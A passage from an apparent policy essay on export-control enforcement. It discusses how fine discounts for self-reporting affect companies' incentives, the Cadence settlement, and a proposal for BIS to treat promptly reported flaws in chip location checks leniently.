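If reporting a violation halves the fine, a company can expect to save money by reporting only when it thinks the government has more than a 50% chance of finding out anyway. Doubling every fine doesn't change that threshold, but it doubles what the company can expect to save by staying silent when discovery is unlikely. Reporting can also lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and criminal charges against employees, so the real threshold is probably higher.

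A larger discount would bring in more reports. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can encourage reporting without weakening deterrence by setting the reduced fine at or just below what a company that doesn't report would expect to pay on average. If the chance of discovery is 20%, a company that reports itself should pay slightly less than a fifth of the full fine. After a violation, it then gains by reporting, but it still expects to pay almost as much for committing one.

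Cadence's settlement suggests that a company that stays quiet at first can still get a reduced fine. Prosecutors counted its failure to disclose the sales against it, and gave it only partial credit for cooperating because it hadn't volunteered relevant messages or arranged interviews with certain staff in China. They still took 20% off the maximum criminal fine. A company deciding whether to confess will compare that discount with the one for coming forward, which should be much larger.

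Faults in a location check deserve more lenient treatment than illegal sales. BIS could promise not to fine a maker that reports a flaw within three days of confirming it and repairs it on schedule. The full penalty per chip would apply if internal records show that the maker knew about the flaw for months. According to CSIS, government-led training that helps exporters avoid violations has slowed as penalties have risen. Restoring that training would cost far less than most of the cases above.
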